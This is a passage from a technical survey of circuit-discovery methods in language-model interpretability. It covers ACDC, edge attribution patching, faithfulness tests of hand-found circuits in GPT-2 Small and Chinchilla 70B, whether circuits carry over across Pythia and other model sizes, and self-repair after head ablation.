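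ACDC begins with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the altered prompt and measures how far the output probabilities move from the full model's. It deletes the edge for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where *G* is the full model, *H* the subgraph so far, *H*<sub>new</sub> the same subgraph without the edge, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The experimenter sets the threshold *τ*. If *τ* is 0.01 and the divergence stands at 0.200, an edge whose removal raises it to 0.204 goes, and one that would raise it to 0.230 stays. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

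This procedure handles redundancy poorly. When either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can delete the first one it reaches without losing the answer, but it then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which edge survives.

Conmy and colleagues mostly checked ACDC against circuits that people had already found by hand. One was for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, ACDC took eight minutes on one GPU to find a subgraph that was enough to do the task. The subgraph had nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

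The nine heads did not include the negative name movers, which appeared only at a much lower threshold, in a subgraph of 443 edges that also contained heads absent from the hand-found circuit. ACDC never found the negative name movers when it maximised the logit difference instead of matching the model's probabilities, because these heads lower the logit difference, so removing them counted as an improvement. Some of the IOI subgraphs found this way had logit differences above 15, several times the full model's.

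### Hand-found circuits under later tests

Conmy and colleagues also used the ACDC software to score the hand-found circuits edge by edge. On 50 prompts from a single template, the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11, rather than 87%. For Greater-Than, the score is the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The circuit scored 72% and the model 84%.

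A third circuit did much worse. It comes from a four-layer model without MLPs and predicts the next argument's name in the documentation of a Python function. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48. The hand-found circuit, with 37 of 1,377 edges, averaged −1.6, so it preferred wrong names on average. The researchers who found it did not have software to test these edges when they proposed them. An ACDC circuit with 34 edges was no better at −1.7, while one with 258 edges reached 0.58, slightly above the full model.

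*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three stricter tests to the same three circuits and to one for induction. The first test requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often across prompts. The second requires the score of the model without the circuit to be statistically independent of the full model's score. The third requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than an edge on an added random path.

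The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests. The Python circuit passed only the third and the induction circuit passed the last two, while two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into artificial models passed all three. The first test is severe because a circuit that falls short on every prompt fails it, however small the shortfall. Shi and colleagues also found that all the circuits were far from random subnetworks, so the failures don't make them worthless. But for two of the circuits, removing a fifth of the edges had little effect on how well they matched the model. Wang and colleagues' minimality test could not have revealed this because it examined heads, not edges.

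### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced these runs with an estimate. If an edge carries *z* on the ordinary prompt and *z′* on the altered one, its score is approximately

$$\left|(z' - z)\cdot \nabla_z\, m\right|$$

where the gradient is the slope of the task metric *m* with respect to the edge's value. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes this for every edge, sorts the scores and keeps the top *k*. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) puts the cost of attribution patching at two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

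The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to *z′*. Suppose the metric is 4 as long as some activation stays above 0.5, and falls steadily to 0 as the activation drops from 0.5 to 0. If the activation is 1 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the altered one, swapping it lowers the metric by 4. But the slope at 1 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at 0 and discards it. EAP also can't use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, where every slope is zero.

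Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, averaging the slope at several points between the ordinary and the altered input. In the example, the slope is 0 over half the distance and 8 over the other half, so the average is 4, which is correct.

EAP-IG still ranks each edge separately, so the top *k* may not connect into a working path from input to output. In 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared it with ACDC at equal circuit sizes. In models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. The comparison used the circuit sizes ACDC had produced, so EAP-IG might do much better with more edges. Even so, the early scores from GPT-2 Small came from hand tracing or from testing edges one at a time, and both methods may be impractical on a much larger model.

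### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first circuit study of a very large model. It examined DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in all.

Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Their prompts listed four options marked A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. To answer correctly, a model must identify the right option and find its letter. Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, although it reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers.

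When the question only asked which option matched a given word, only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had learned to reply with one of the four letters but not to choose the right one, so their difficulty with multiple-choice questions lies partly in matching answers to letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that such questions are rare in the training data. They studied only how the 70B model selects the letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

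#### Finding the output heads and MLP layers

The Chinchilla study used six MMLU topics on which the model does well. For each attention head and MLP layer, it computed the direct effect on the logit of each of the four answer letters, then subtracted the average of the four effects. For example, a component that adds 0.9 to the correct letter and 0.1 to each of the others has an average effect of 0.3, so its net effect on the correct letter is 0.6. Subtracting the average excludes components that only make the model more likely to answer with a letter, whichever letter that is.

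Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. These 45 components are under 1% of the model's heads and MLP layers. That total excludes components with a negative effect, and the 80% is a share of direct contributions rather than a faithfulness score.

Lieberum and colleagues tested the 45 components together by running the model on one question and inserting the components' outputs from another question with a different correct letter. The model then mostly gave the second question's letter. They report that this recovered most of the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct letter) and most of the accuracy, and show the results in charts without giving a percentage.

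This is a weaker test than the ones on GPT-2 Small. The inserted outputs already contain the second question's answer, so the experiment shows that the 45 components deliver the answer to the output, but not that they compute it. The rest of the model also kept running normally on the first question, whereas a faithfulness test would have ablated it.

Tests on one component at a time gave messier results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this, though they suggested that later layers may tone down overconfident answers. When the correct answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. The researchers suspected backup behaviour of some kind, and dropped a plan to filter the list of components by total effect.

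#### From 128 dimensions to three

The 32 heads fall into roughly four groups. Some attend to the correct letter, some attend to all four letters equally, some always attend to the same letter, and the rest seem to amplify what is already in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues focused on the "correct letter" heads, which form their queries using information from earlier heads. Those earlier heads, chiefly L24H18, attend to the text of the correct answer.

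Each attention head in this model uses 128-dimensional queries, keys and values. Lieberum and colleagues collected these vectors on 1,024 prompts, subtracted the average query and key, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors varied most. Three directions captured 65–80% of the variance in queries and keys and 80–90% of the variance in values.

They then compressed the heads to those three directions. Inserting the heads' attention from another prompt had the same effect on the loss whether the queries and keys were compressed or full. They tested the compressed values only on the heads' direct effect, which hardly changed. In the head with the largest direct effect, L40H62, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter pointed towards the matching corner.

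#### Randomised labels

Three directions are few enough to interpret, and the natural guess was that they encode an item's position in a list. The head would then attend to the third option, for example, based on its position, whatever its label. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the directions they had found with options labelled A to D.

Changing the punctuation between the options or deleting the introductory sentence made no real difference. But with random capitals such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the right directions but were shorter, so the match between them was weaker. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

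So the directions encode something like "third item in a list" mixed with something specific to the letter C. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' operation as a few lines of pseudocode but warned that the variable names are only approximately right. The compression had looked lossless on A-to-D questions, and those results gave no sign that the explanation would fail on other labels.

Lieberum and colleagues used direct effects, attention patterns and activation patching to identify a small set of components in the 70B model, much as earlier work had in GPT-2 Small. But their explanation was partial, even for the heads they studied most closely. It covers a single task, and only the last stage of the computation, after the model has determined the answer. The study also can't show whether a circuit stays the same as a model grows, because the 7B model can't do the task and so there was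 no smaller Chinchilla circuit for comparison.

### Early faithfulness figures

The scores below use different metrics, and for Chinchilla the test itself was different.

| Study | Model | Size | Task | Unit | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 117M | IOI | 26 heads, all MLP layers left running | Logit difference, circuit against model | 3.10 of 3.56 (87%) |
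| Conmy and colleagues, same circuit | GPT-2 Small | 117M | IOI, one template | 1,041 edges | Logit difference, circuit against model | 3.24 of 4.11 (79%) |
| Conmy and colleagues, hand-found circuit | GPT-2 Small | 117M | Greater-Than | 262 edges | Probability difference, circuit against model | 72% against 84% |
| Conmy and colleagues, hand-found circuit | Attention-only model | Four layers | Python documentation | 37 of 1,377 edges | Logit difference, circuit against model | −1.6 against 0.48 |
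| Conmy and colleagues, ACDC circuit | Same model | Four layers | Python documentation | 258 of 1,377 edges | Logit difference, circuit against model | 0.58 against 0.48 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla | 70B | MMLU, six topics | 32 heads and 13 MLP layers | Share of total positive direct effect | 80% |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla | 70B | MMLU, six topics | Same 45 components | Loss and accuracy recovered when inserted together | "Most", with no percentage given |

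## The case that circuits in small models predict those in larger ones

Lieberum and colleagues studied a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model but had no circuit from a smaller Chinchilla model to compare it with. Others have compared models of different sizes on easier tasks, and some conclude that a circuit in a small model is informative about a larger one.

### Why models might learn the same circuits

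Models of similar design trained to predict similar text face the same problems, so the same solutions should reduce their errors. If copying a name from earlier in the sentence helps a model with 160 million parameters, it also helps one with 2.8 billion. The general idea began in research on image models, where Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that analogous features and circuits recur across models, which they called the universality hypothesis.

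Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, connect their results to the quantization model of neural scaling, which might explain why this happens. Under this theory, a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. Models trained on the same text would then learn the common skills at about the same time, and a larger model would differ mainly in learning more of the rarer ones. If so, a circuit for a common skill should appear in both small and large models.

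Circuit searches also take much less compute in small models, which is a practical reason to study them. Tigges and colleagues write cautiously that small models "can sometimes provide insights applicable to larger models".

### The IOI algorithm in Pythia

The Pythia models suit this comparison because they share training data and their developers published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each model. Tigges and colleagues followed the models over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured task performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but looked for circuits only in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion, because searching the 6.9B and 12B models would have taken too much compute.

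The study used IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" instead of "she". At each checkpoint, the researchers ran EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

By the end of training, every model except the smallest did about equally well on each task. The models also learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Name mover heads, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while a model was learning IOI or just before. But the 6.9B and 12B models learned IOI more slowly than the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at a pace closer to Pythia-160M's.

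Individual heads did not keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head (a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11") lost that function late in training, while another head took on more of it. Performance stayed steady despite these changes. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they did not test that explanation.

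#### How they tested whether the algorithm persists

When new heads replace old ones, they might solve the task in a new way. To find out, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps and measured how much of each step the known types of head account for:

- At the output, they took the direct effect of the name mover and copy suppression heads as a share of the direct effect of all heads.
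- One step earlier, they took the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers as a share of the effect of all heads that feed into the name movers.
- At the start of the circuit, they took the effect of the induction and duplicate token heads on the S-inhibition heads, again as a share of the effect of all heads.

The score for the output step is the share of the heads' total direct effect that comes from name mover and copy suppression heads, adding effects by size and ignoring their signs. If those heads' effects total 2.4 and all other heads' total 0.6, the score is 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. If a model switched to a different algorithm, other heads would supply more of the effect and the score would drop.

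No such drop occurred in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters once the circuit had formed. The output step scored above 70%, and the other two steps generally scored above 50%. This is good evidence that models across this range, which spans a factor of about 18 in size, use the same broad algorithm.

The circuits could still differ despite these scores. At the two earlier steps, unclassified heads may supply almost half of the effect. The test for induction and duplicate token heads was also lenient, since a head needed only an above-average score to qualify. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads, unlike those of the larger models.

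The same type of head can have opposite effects on the answer in different model families. In Pythia, copy suppression heads help the model by suppressing the wrong name, which appears twice in the prompt, whereas in GPT-2 Small they suppress the correct one. This matters for self-repair because a head that suppresses the wrong name would not obviously repair anything if it stopped doing so. Knowing a head's type is therefore not enough to predict the amount of repair.

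### Evidence from other model families

Tigges and colleagues tested only Pythia models, so they could not tell whether the result depends on Pythia's design and training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B with two models from another developer, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token. Both OLMo models were trained on a different collection of text from Pythia.

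In all three, two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit already qualified as induction heads within the first 2% of training. But when Xu compared the full early and final circuits, only about a third of the heads found in either were in both, because many early induction heads had lost the role and others had taken it on. The function stayed stable while the set of heads changed, as Tigges and colleagues also found in Pythia, and here the pattern holds across model designs and training text.

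Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains, are common in trained models but developed less uniformly. In Pythia and OLMoE their share rose gradually, while in OLMo it jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Xu measured models of only one size class, so the study supports universality between families but can't show whether it holds in larger models.

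#### Animacy circuits in four models

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used EAP-IG to search for circuits in models of different families and sizes: GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should predict a word for a person, such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word for a thing, such as "storm". The researchers compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of more than 400 nouns for things. They used only prompts that each model got right, slightly under half of the sentence pairs.

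The circuits were similar in outline. The first MLP layer prepared information about the verb, later MLP layers turned it into a preference for a person or a thing, and attention heads mostly moved information between positions. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and searched again for a backup. They found nothing with faithfulness above 0.001 in any model, though they note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

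The similarity was weaker when they tested the circuits on sentences from BLiMP, a public set of grammar tests. The GPT-2 circuit chose the right kind of noun 95% of the time, the Llama circuit 91%, the Gemma circuit 70% and the Qwen circuit 33%. The full Qwen model was right 84% of the time, so the failure came from the circuit. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 Small would have predicted the general outline of Qwen's circuit correctly but greatly overestimated its accuracy on new sentences.

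### Different edges, same computation

A small and a large model whose circuits have different edges could still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence for this, although it compares circuits within each model, not between models. It tests five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target.

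They varied only how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, ACDC found 75 circuits in all. The circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words, and different ones, but repeated searches within one band also returned different edges. Edges found in only one band also helped with the others, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

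The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The researchers also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement and got similar results.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore removes one objection to universality, because finding different edges in two models is poor evidence that they compute differently. But it also weakens any prediction about which edges a larger model will use, or how many. ACDC seems to return one of many subgraphs that work about equally well. Moving to the next higher or lower pruning threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two or three but changed the circuits' performance on other bands by at most 5.5 percentage points.

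The problem of multiple valid explanations for the same behaviour may get worse as models grow. In toy networks small enough to search exhaustively, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many such explanations, and their number rose steeply with network size.

### Circuit size as models grow

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to have larger circuits. For each task, they averaged the number of heads and MLP layers in a model's circuit over all its checkpoints. The correlation between this average and model size was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. They attribute this to larger models having more heads that share the same role, rather than heads with more specialised roles.

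The trend is plausible, but the correlations support it less strongly than they appear to. If the calculation covers all six Pythia models in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and only the Greater-Than figure does. The averages also include early checkpoints, when a model can't yet do the task and, according to the paper, the circuits are generally not meaningful. And a correlation doesn't show how many components a model ten times larger would need.

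Circuits in larger models can have more edges even when they make up a smaller share of the whole graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the share of edges in the circuit falls from 32.9% in Pythia-70M to 2.6% in Pythia-1.4B. Multiplying the shares by the size of each graph gives roughly 440 edges at 70 million parameters, 1,400 at 160 million, 3,500 at 410 million, 940 at 1 billion and 2,100 at 1.4 billion. The count probably drops at 1 billion because Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, so its graph has about 10,000 edges, compared with 81,000. The circuit also matches the full model less closely at 1.4 billion parameters than at 70 million, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.50 compared with 0.24, so the counts do not compare circuits of equal faithfulness.

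Punzo and colleagues set a common target of 85% faithfulness. Qwen 3 4B reached it with 1.74% of its edges, while the other three models needed 7–13%. By count, however, Qwen's circuit is the second largest, with 12,017 edges, compared with 16,806 in Llama, 4,992 in Gemma and 1,342 in GPT-2 Small. Their description of Qwen's circuit as much smaller than the others is therefore true only of the share of edges.

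#### Balanced parentheses

The number of components varies most erratically in a study of computer code. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models unfinished lines such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. The models' tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model must choose between these four tokens.

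To find circuits, they kept all the MLP layers and added attention heads in order of importance. They accepted a circuit once its faithfulness reached 0.9, so the scores are all high by design. The useful result is the number of heads each model needed. A head counts once for every token position at which the circuit includes it, so the total can exceed the number of heads in the model.

| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three | Four |
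|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama2-7b | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama-7b | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

A dash means that the model almost never gave the right answer, so there was no circuit to find.

All seven models got every two-parenthesis prompt right, but the number of heads they needed ranged from 1 to 8,179. Within the GPT-2 family, the number rose steeply with size. Extending that trend to 7 billion parameters would predict well over 8,000 heads, but the three models of about that size needed 24, 23 and 5. These models differ in more than size, but the number also varied among models of nearly equal size. For three parentheses, Llama2-7b needed 50 heads, CodeLlama-7b 5 and Pythia-6.9b 146.

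Some of this variation may come from the method. Faithfulness depends on how each prompt differs from an altered version of it, and Rai and colleagues relaxed their rules for choosing altered prompts when no candidate passed. Redundancy probably contributes too. In Pythia-6.9b, they raised accuracy on the four-parenthesis prompts from 83% to about 100% by amplifying the output of four heads, then got the same result with four entirely different heads. When several sets of heads can do the same job, the number of heads in a circuit depends partly on which ones the search ranks first.

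The general explanation of how the models do the task carries over much better. In all seven models, most of the useful heads are accurate for only one number of parentheses, and components that promote the right token usually promote wrong ones too. The models make mistakes when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones.

### How far the inference reaches

These studies give much stronger evidence that mechanisms are similar across model sizes than that magnitudes are. Tigges and colleagues report that the IOI algorithm persists in Pythia while the circuits that carry it out grow, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that self-repair falls with size in the same family. Supporters of the small-model approach can accept this because, in their view, the small model suggests which steps and types of head to look for, and researchers can then measure the larger model directly.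 That is a reasonable defence of working on small models, but it does not justify applying a figure such as 87% faithfulness or 70% repair to larger ones.

Another weakness is that researchers can only compare circuits across sizes on tasks that the smallest models can do, and models are probably most alike on those tasks. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks allow more kinds of solution and may show different trends. Some abilities have no small-model circuit to study, such as answering the multiple-choice questions that only Chinchilla 70B could answer.

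One reply is that models may build harder abilities out of simple parts. There is some evidence for this in Llama-2 7B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied the model as it worked through problems step by step, and found that the heads they had identified for induction alone kept over 90% accuracy on every type of sub-task. If models do build abilities this way, researchers could learn about the parts from a small model, though not about how a larger model combines them.

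The range of sizes is also narrow. Tigges and colleagues traced the IOI algorithm across an 18-fold increase in model size, and Chinchilla 70B is 25 times as large as the largest model in which they traced it. The pattern might well hold across another 18-fold increase, but the next two models in size, at 6.9B and 12B, give some reason for caution. They learned IOI more slowly than several smaller models, and Tigges and colleagues did not examine their circuits. The slower learning may not indicate a different algorithm, since both models ended up doing the task about as well as the others.

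Deployed models are also fine-tuned after pretraining, the stage that these Pythia checkpoints cover. The IOI algorithm stayed stable through most of 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, which suggests that training on more such text would not disturb it. But fine-tuning also changes the kind of data a model learns from, and Tigges and colleagues did not test its effect.

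## The case that self-repair weakens as models grow

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared self-repair across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. After similar damage to the heads that supply the answer on IOI, the three smaller models recovered the whole loss, while the two largest recovered about a third of it. This is the main evidence that self-repair figures from small models are too high for large ones.

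### Matching the damage, not the number of heads

Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the retrieval heads with the largest direct effect on the logit difference, excluding any copy-suppression heads. "Retrieval heads" is their term for the counterparts of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads.

The simplest comparison is to ablate the top ten heads in every model. In this test, repair fell from about 80% of the deficit at 410 million parameters to about 29% at 12 billion. But the ten heads had contributed from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so the ablation removed nearly three times as much from some models as from others.

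This matters if there is a limit to how much a network can compensate. Suppose two models can each supply at most 1.0 logit of repair. The first loses 1.3 logits and recovers 77% of them, while the second loses 3.7 and recovers 27%. The second looks much worse at self-repair, although both recovered the same amount. Copy suppression plausibly has a limit like this, because once a head has stopped suppressing the correct name, it can contribute little more repair. In Pythia-410M, the suppression had almost disappeared by the time the tenth head was ablated.

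Gupta and colleagues therefore matched the deficit across models. On 1,000 exploratory prompts, they ablated heads in each model until the lost direct contribution was close to a target. If ablating a whole head would have overshot the target, they only weakened it. They then applied the same ablations to 2,000 new prompts. In their main comparison, the deficits were between 0.76 and 0.89 logits. The intact models have similar logit differences, from 3.95 to 5.05, so each deficit was roughly a fifth or a sixth of the original difference.

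### Accounting for the deficit

Let *m* be the logit difference, *a<sub>i</sub>* the direct contribution of component *i* to it (calculated with the scale factor from the intact run), and Δ the value after the ablation minus the value before. Gupta and colleagues divide the components into the ablated heads *T*, the copy-suppression heads *CS*, and everything else, *O*. The change in the score is then

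$$\Delta m = \sum_{i \in T}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i \in CS}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i \in O}\Delta a_i + N$$

where *N* is the part of the change that the fixed-scale terms miss, which comes from the final normalisation.

The first sum is the lost direct contribution, or minus the deficit *D*. The second is the copy-suppression release *R*, which is positive when those heads subtract less than before. The third is the backup response *B*, the net change in all the remaining heads and MLP layers. The output harm *H* is the fall in the score, so *H* = −Δ*m*, and rearranging gives

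$$H = D - R - B - N$$

This identity holds by definition because *N* is the remainder after the other terms. It therefore shows where a change occurred but not what caused it.

For Pythia-410M, the deficit was 0.797 logits. Copy-suppression heads released 0.583, other attention heads contributed 0.171 more than before, the MLP layers contributed 0.010 less, and normalisation added 0.120. The harm was 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.171 + 0.010 − 0.120 = −0.067, so the model's output favoured the correct name slightly more strongly after the removal of some of the heads that had promoted that name.

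For Pythia-12B, the deficit was 0.851 logits. Copy-suppression release offset 0.076 of it, attention heads 0.071, MLP layers 0.073 and normalisation 0.049. Together they offset only 0.269, leaving a deficit of about 0.58 logits.

The last column below shows the fractional repair, (*D* − *H*) / *D*, which is the repair divided by the deficit. Because it is a ratio of averages, prompts on which the heads contributed almost nothing cannot distort it as they would an average of percentages.

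| Pythia model | Deficit | Copy-suppression release | Attention response | MLP response | Normalisation | Output harm | Fractional repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
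| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models have similar total repair, but it comes from different sources. Copy-suppression release accounted for most of the repair at 410M and none of it at 1B or 1.4B, where the repair came from other attention heads instead. Total repair fell sharply between 1.4B and 2.8B because this attention response fell from 0.754 to 0.093 logits, while copy-suppression release increased. Gupta and colleagues used two copy-suppression heads at every size. If a model has others, their release counts as attention response, which changes the split between the columns but not the total.

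The contrast between the smallest and largest models also holds at a smaller deficit. Using the exploratory prompts, Gupta and colleagues estimated that with a deficit of exactly 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M would recover about 0.55 logits (110%) and Pythia-12B about 0.12 (24%).

The 32% at 6.9B is not directly comparable to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported for a model of about the same size, because they ablated whole layers on factual prompts.

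### A steady decline or a plateau

Repair clearly drops between 1.4B and 2.8B, but it is much less clear whether it keeps dropping beyond 12B, because the last two values are almost equal. Simple curves fitted to the six percentages, with model size on a logarithmic scale, illustrate how uncertain the trend is. These curves do not come from the paper.

| Curve | Typical miss, in percentage points | Repair at 70B | Repair at 1 trillion |
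|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 70 points with each tenfold increase in size | 18 | −30% | −111% |
| Falls to about a third of its value with each tenfold increase | 23 | 13% | 4% |
| Falls in a straight line to 6.9B, then stays level | 18 | 34% | 34% |

The straight line and the plateau fit equally well, with a root-mean-square error of 18 points. But the straight line reaches zero at about 27 billion parameters, and beyond that it predicts downstream breakage instead of repair. The plateau predicts that a larger model of any size would still recover about a third of the loss. A step from about 113% in the three smaller models to about 37% in the three larger ones fits better than any curve in the table, with an error of 9 points, but six points are easy to fit closely when you can choose where to put the step.

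The choice between these curves depends heavily on the 12B model. The three smallest models differ by up to 24 points with no consistent trend, so a 10-point difference at 12B could easily be an accident of one training run. A value of 22% at 12B would make the decline look steady, while 42% would make repair look as if it had begun to recover. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty because they cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models.

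The larger Pythia models also had less training relative to their size. All the models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 tokens per parameter at 410M but only 25 at 12B. This difference could explain part of the fall in repair. If so, a large model with much more training might not follow any of these curves.

### Holding the backup heads fixed

The attention response at 12B was only 0.071 logits, which could mean that backup heads have nearly stopped responding. Gupta and colleagues tested this by blocking the response. In each model, they selected the smallest group of heads that supplied 90% of the positive attention response on the exploratory prompts, which was one head at 1B and 34 at 12B. They then ablated the retrieval heads again while holding the selected backup heads' outputs at the answer position to their values from the intact run. All later computation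 ran normally.

At 12B, holding the backup heads fixed raised output harm from 0.581 to 0.878 logits. Their adjustments had therefore prevented about 0.30 logits of harm, four times the net attention response. The two numbers can differ because increases and decreases offset each other in the net response. If some heads contribute 0.30 more and others 0.23 less, the net response is 0.07, but blocking only the increases adds 0.30 logits of harm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such cancellation might explain the small net response in large models, though they have not tested it. The numbers can also differ because holding a head fixed removes its influence on later components, which its direct contribution does not include.

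At 1B the mismatch goes the other way. The net attention response was 1.106 logits, but holding the one selected backup head fixed added only 0.101 logits of harm, so something else must have compensated in its place. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised the harm to 0.815 logits, roughly the whole deficit.

Holding backup heads fixed added 0.145 logits of harm at 410M, 0.381 at 1.4B, 0.840 at 2.8B and 0.114 at 6.9B, so the extra harm doesn't shrink steadily with size. Backup heads are still active in the larger models, but the net benefit of all the changes together has become small. At 12B, with both backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed, the harm was 1.018 logits, more than the 0.851 that the ablation had removed, so the rest of the network made the damage worse.

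In another test, Gupta and colleagues left the retrieval heads running but removed their output from the input of selected later heads. The backup heads hardly responded, although they had increased their contributions after full ablation. They therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the network, similar to what McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. If so, their behaviour in a larger model would be hard to predict from the retrieval heads alone.

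### The overshoot hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation for why copy-suppression release declines as models grow. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average logit difference rises above its final value in the middle of the network and then falls. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it is highest at the output.

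They call the rise an overshoot, and suggest that smaller models boost the correct name too much and rely on late copy suppression to correct the excess. Larger models would form the answer more precisely and need less correction. In intact runs, copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits at 410M, or 25% of the logit difference, and 0.2 logits at 12B, or 5%. Weaker suppression leaves less to release when the retrieval heads are ablated. If this explanation is right, much of the repair in small models is a side effect of a correction they were already making, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account of repair.

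Gupta and colleagues measured overshoot and suppression at about ten checkpoints during the training of four Pythia models. The two broadly rose and fell together. This is only a correlation, because no one has trained a model with the overshoot removed to check whether suppression still develops. A third factor, such as how quickly the model learns to copy names, could produce both.

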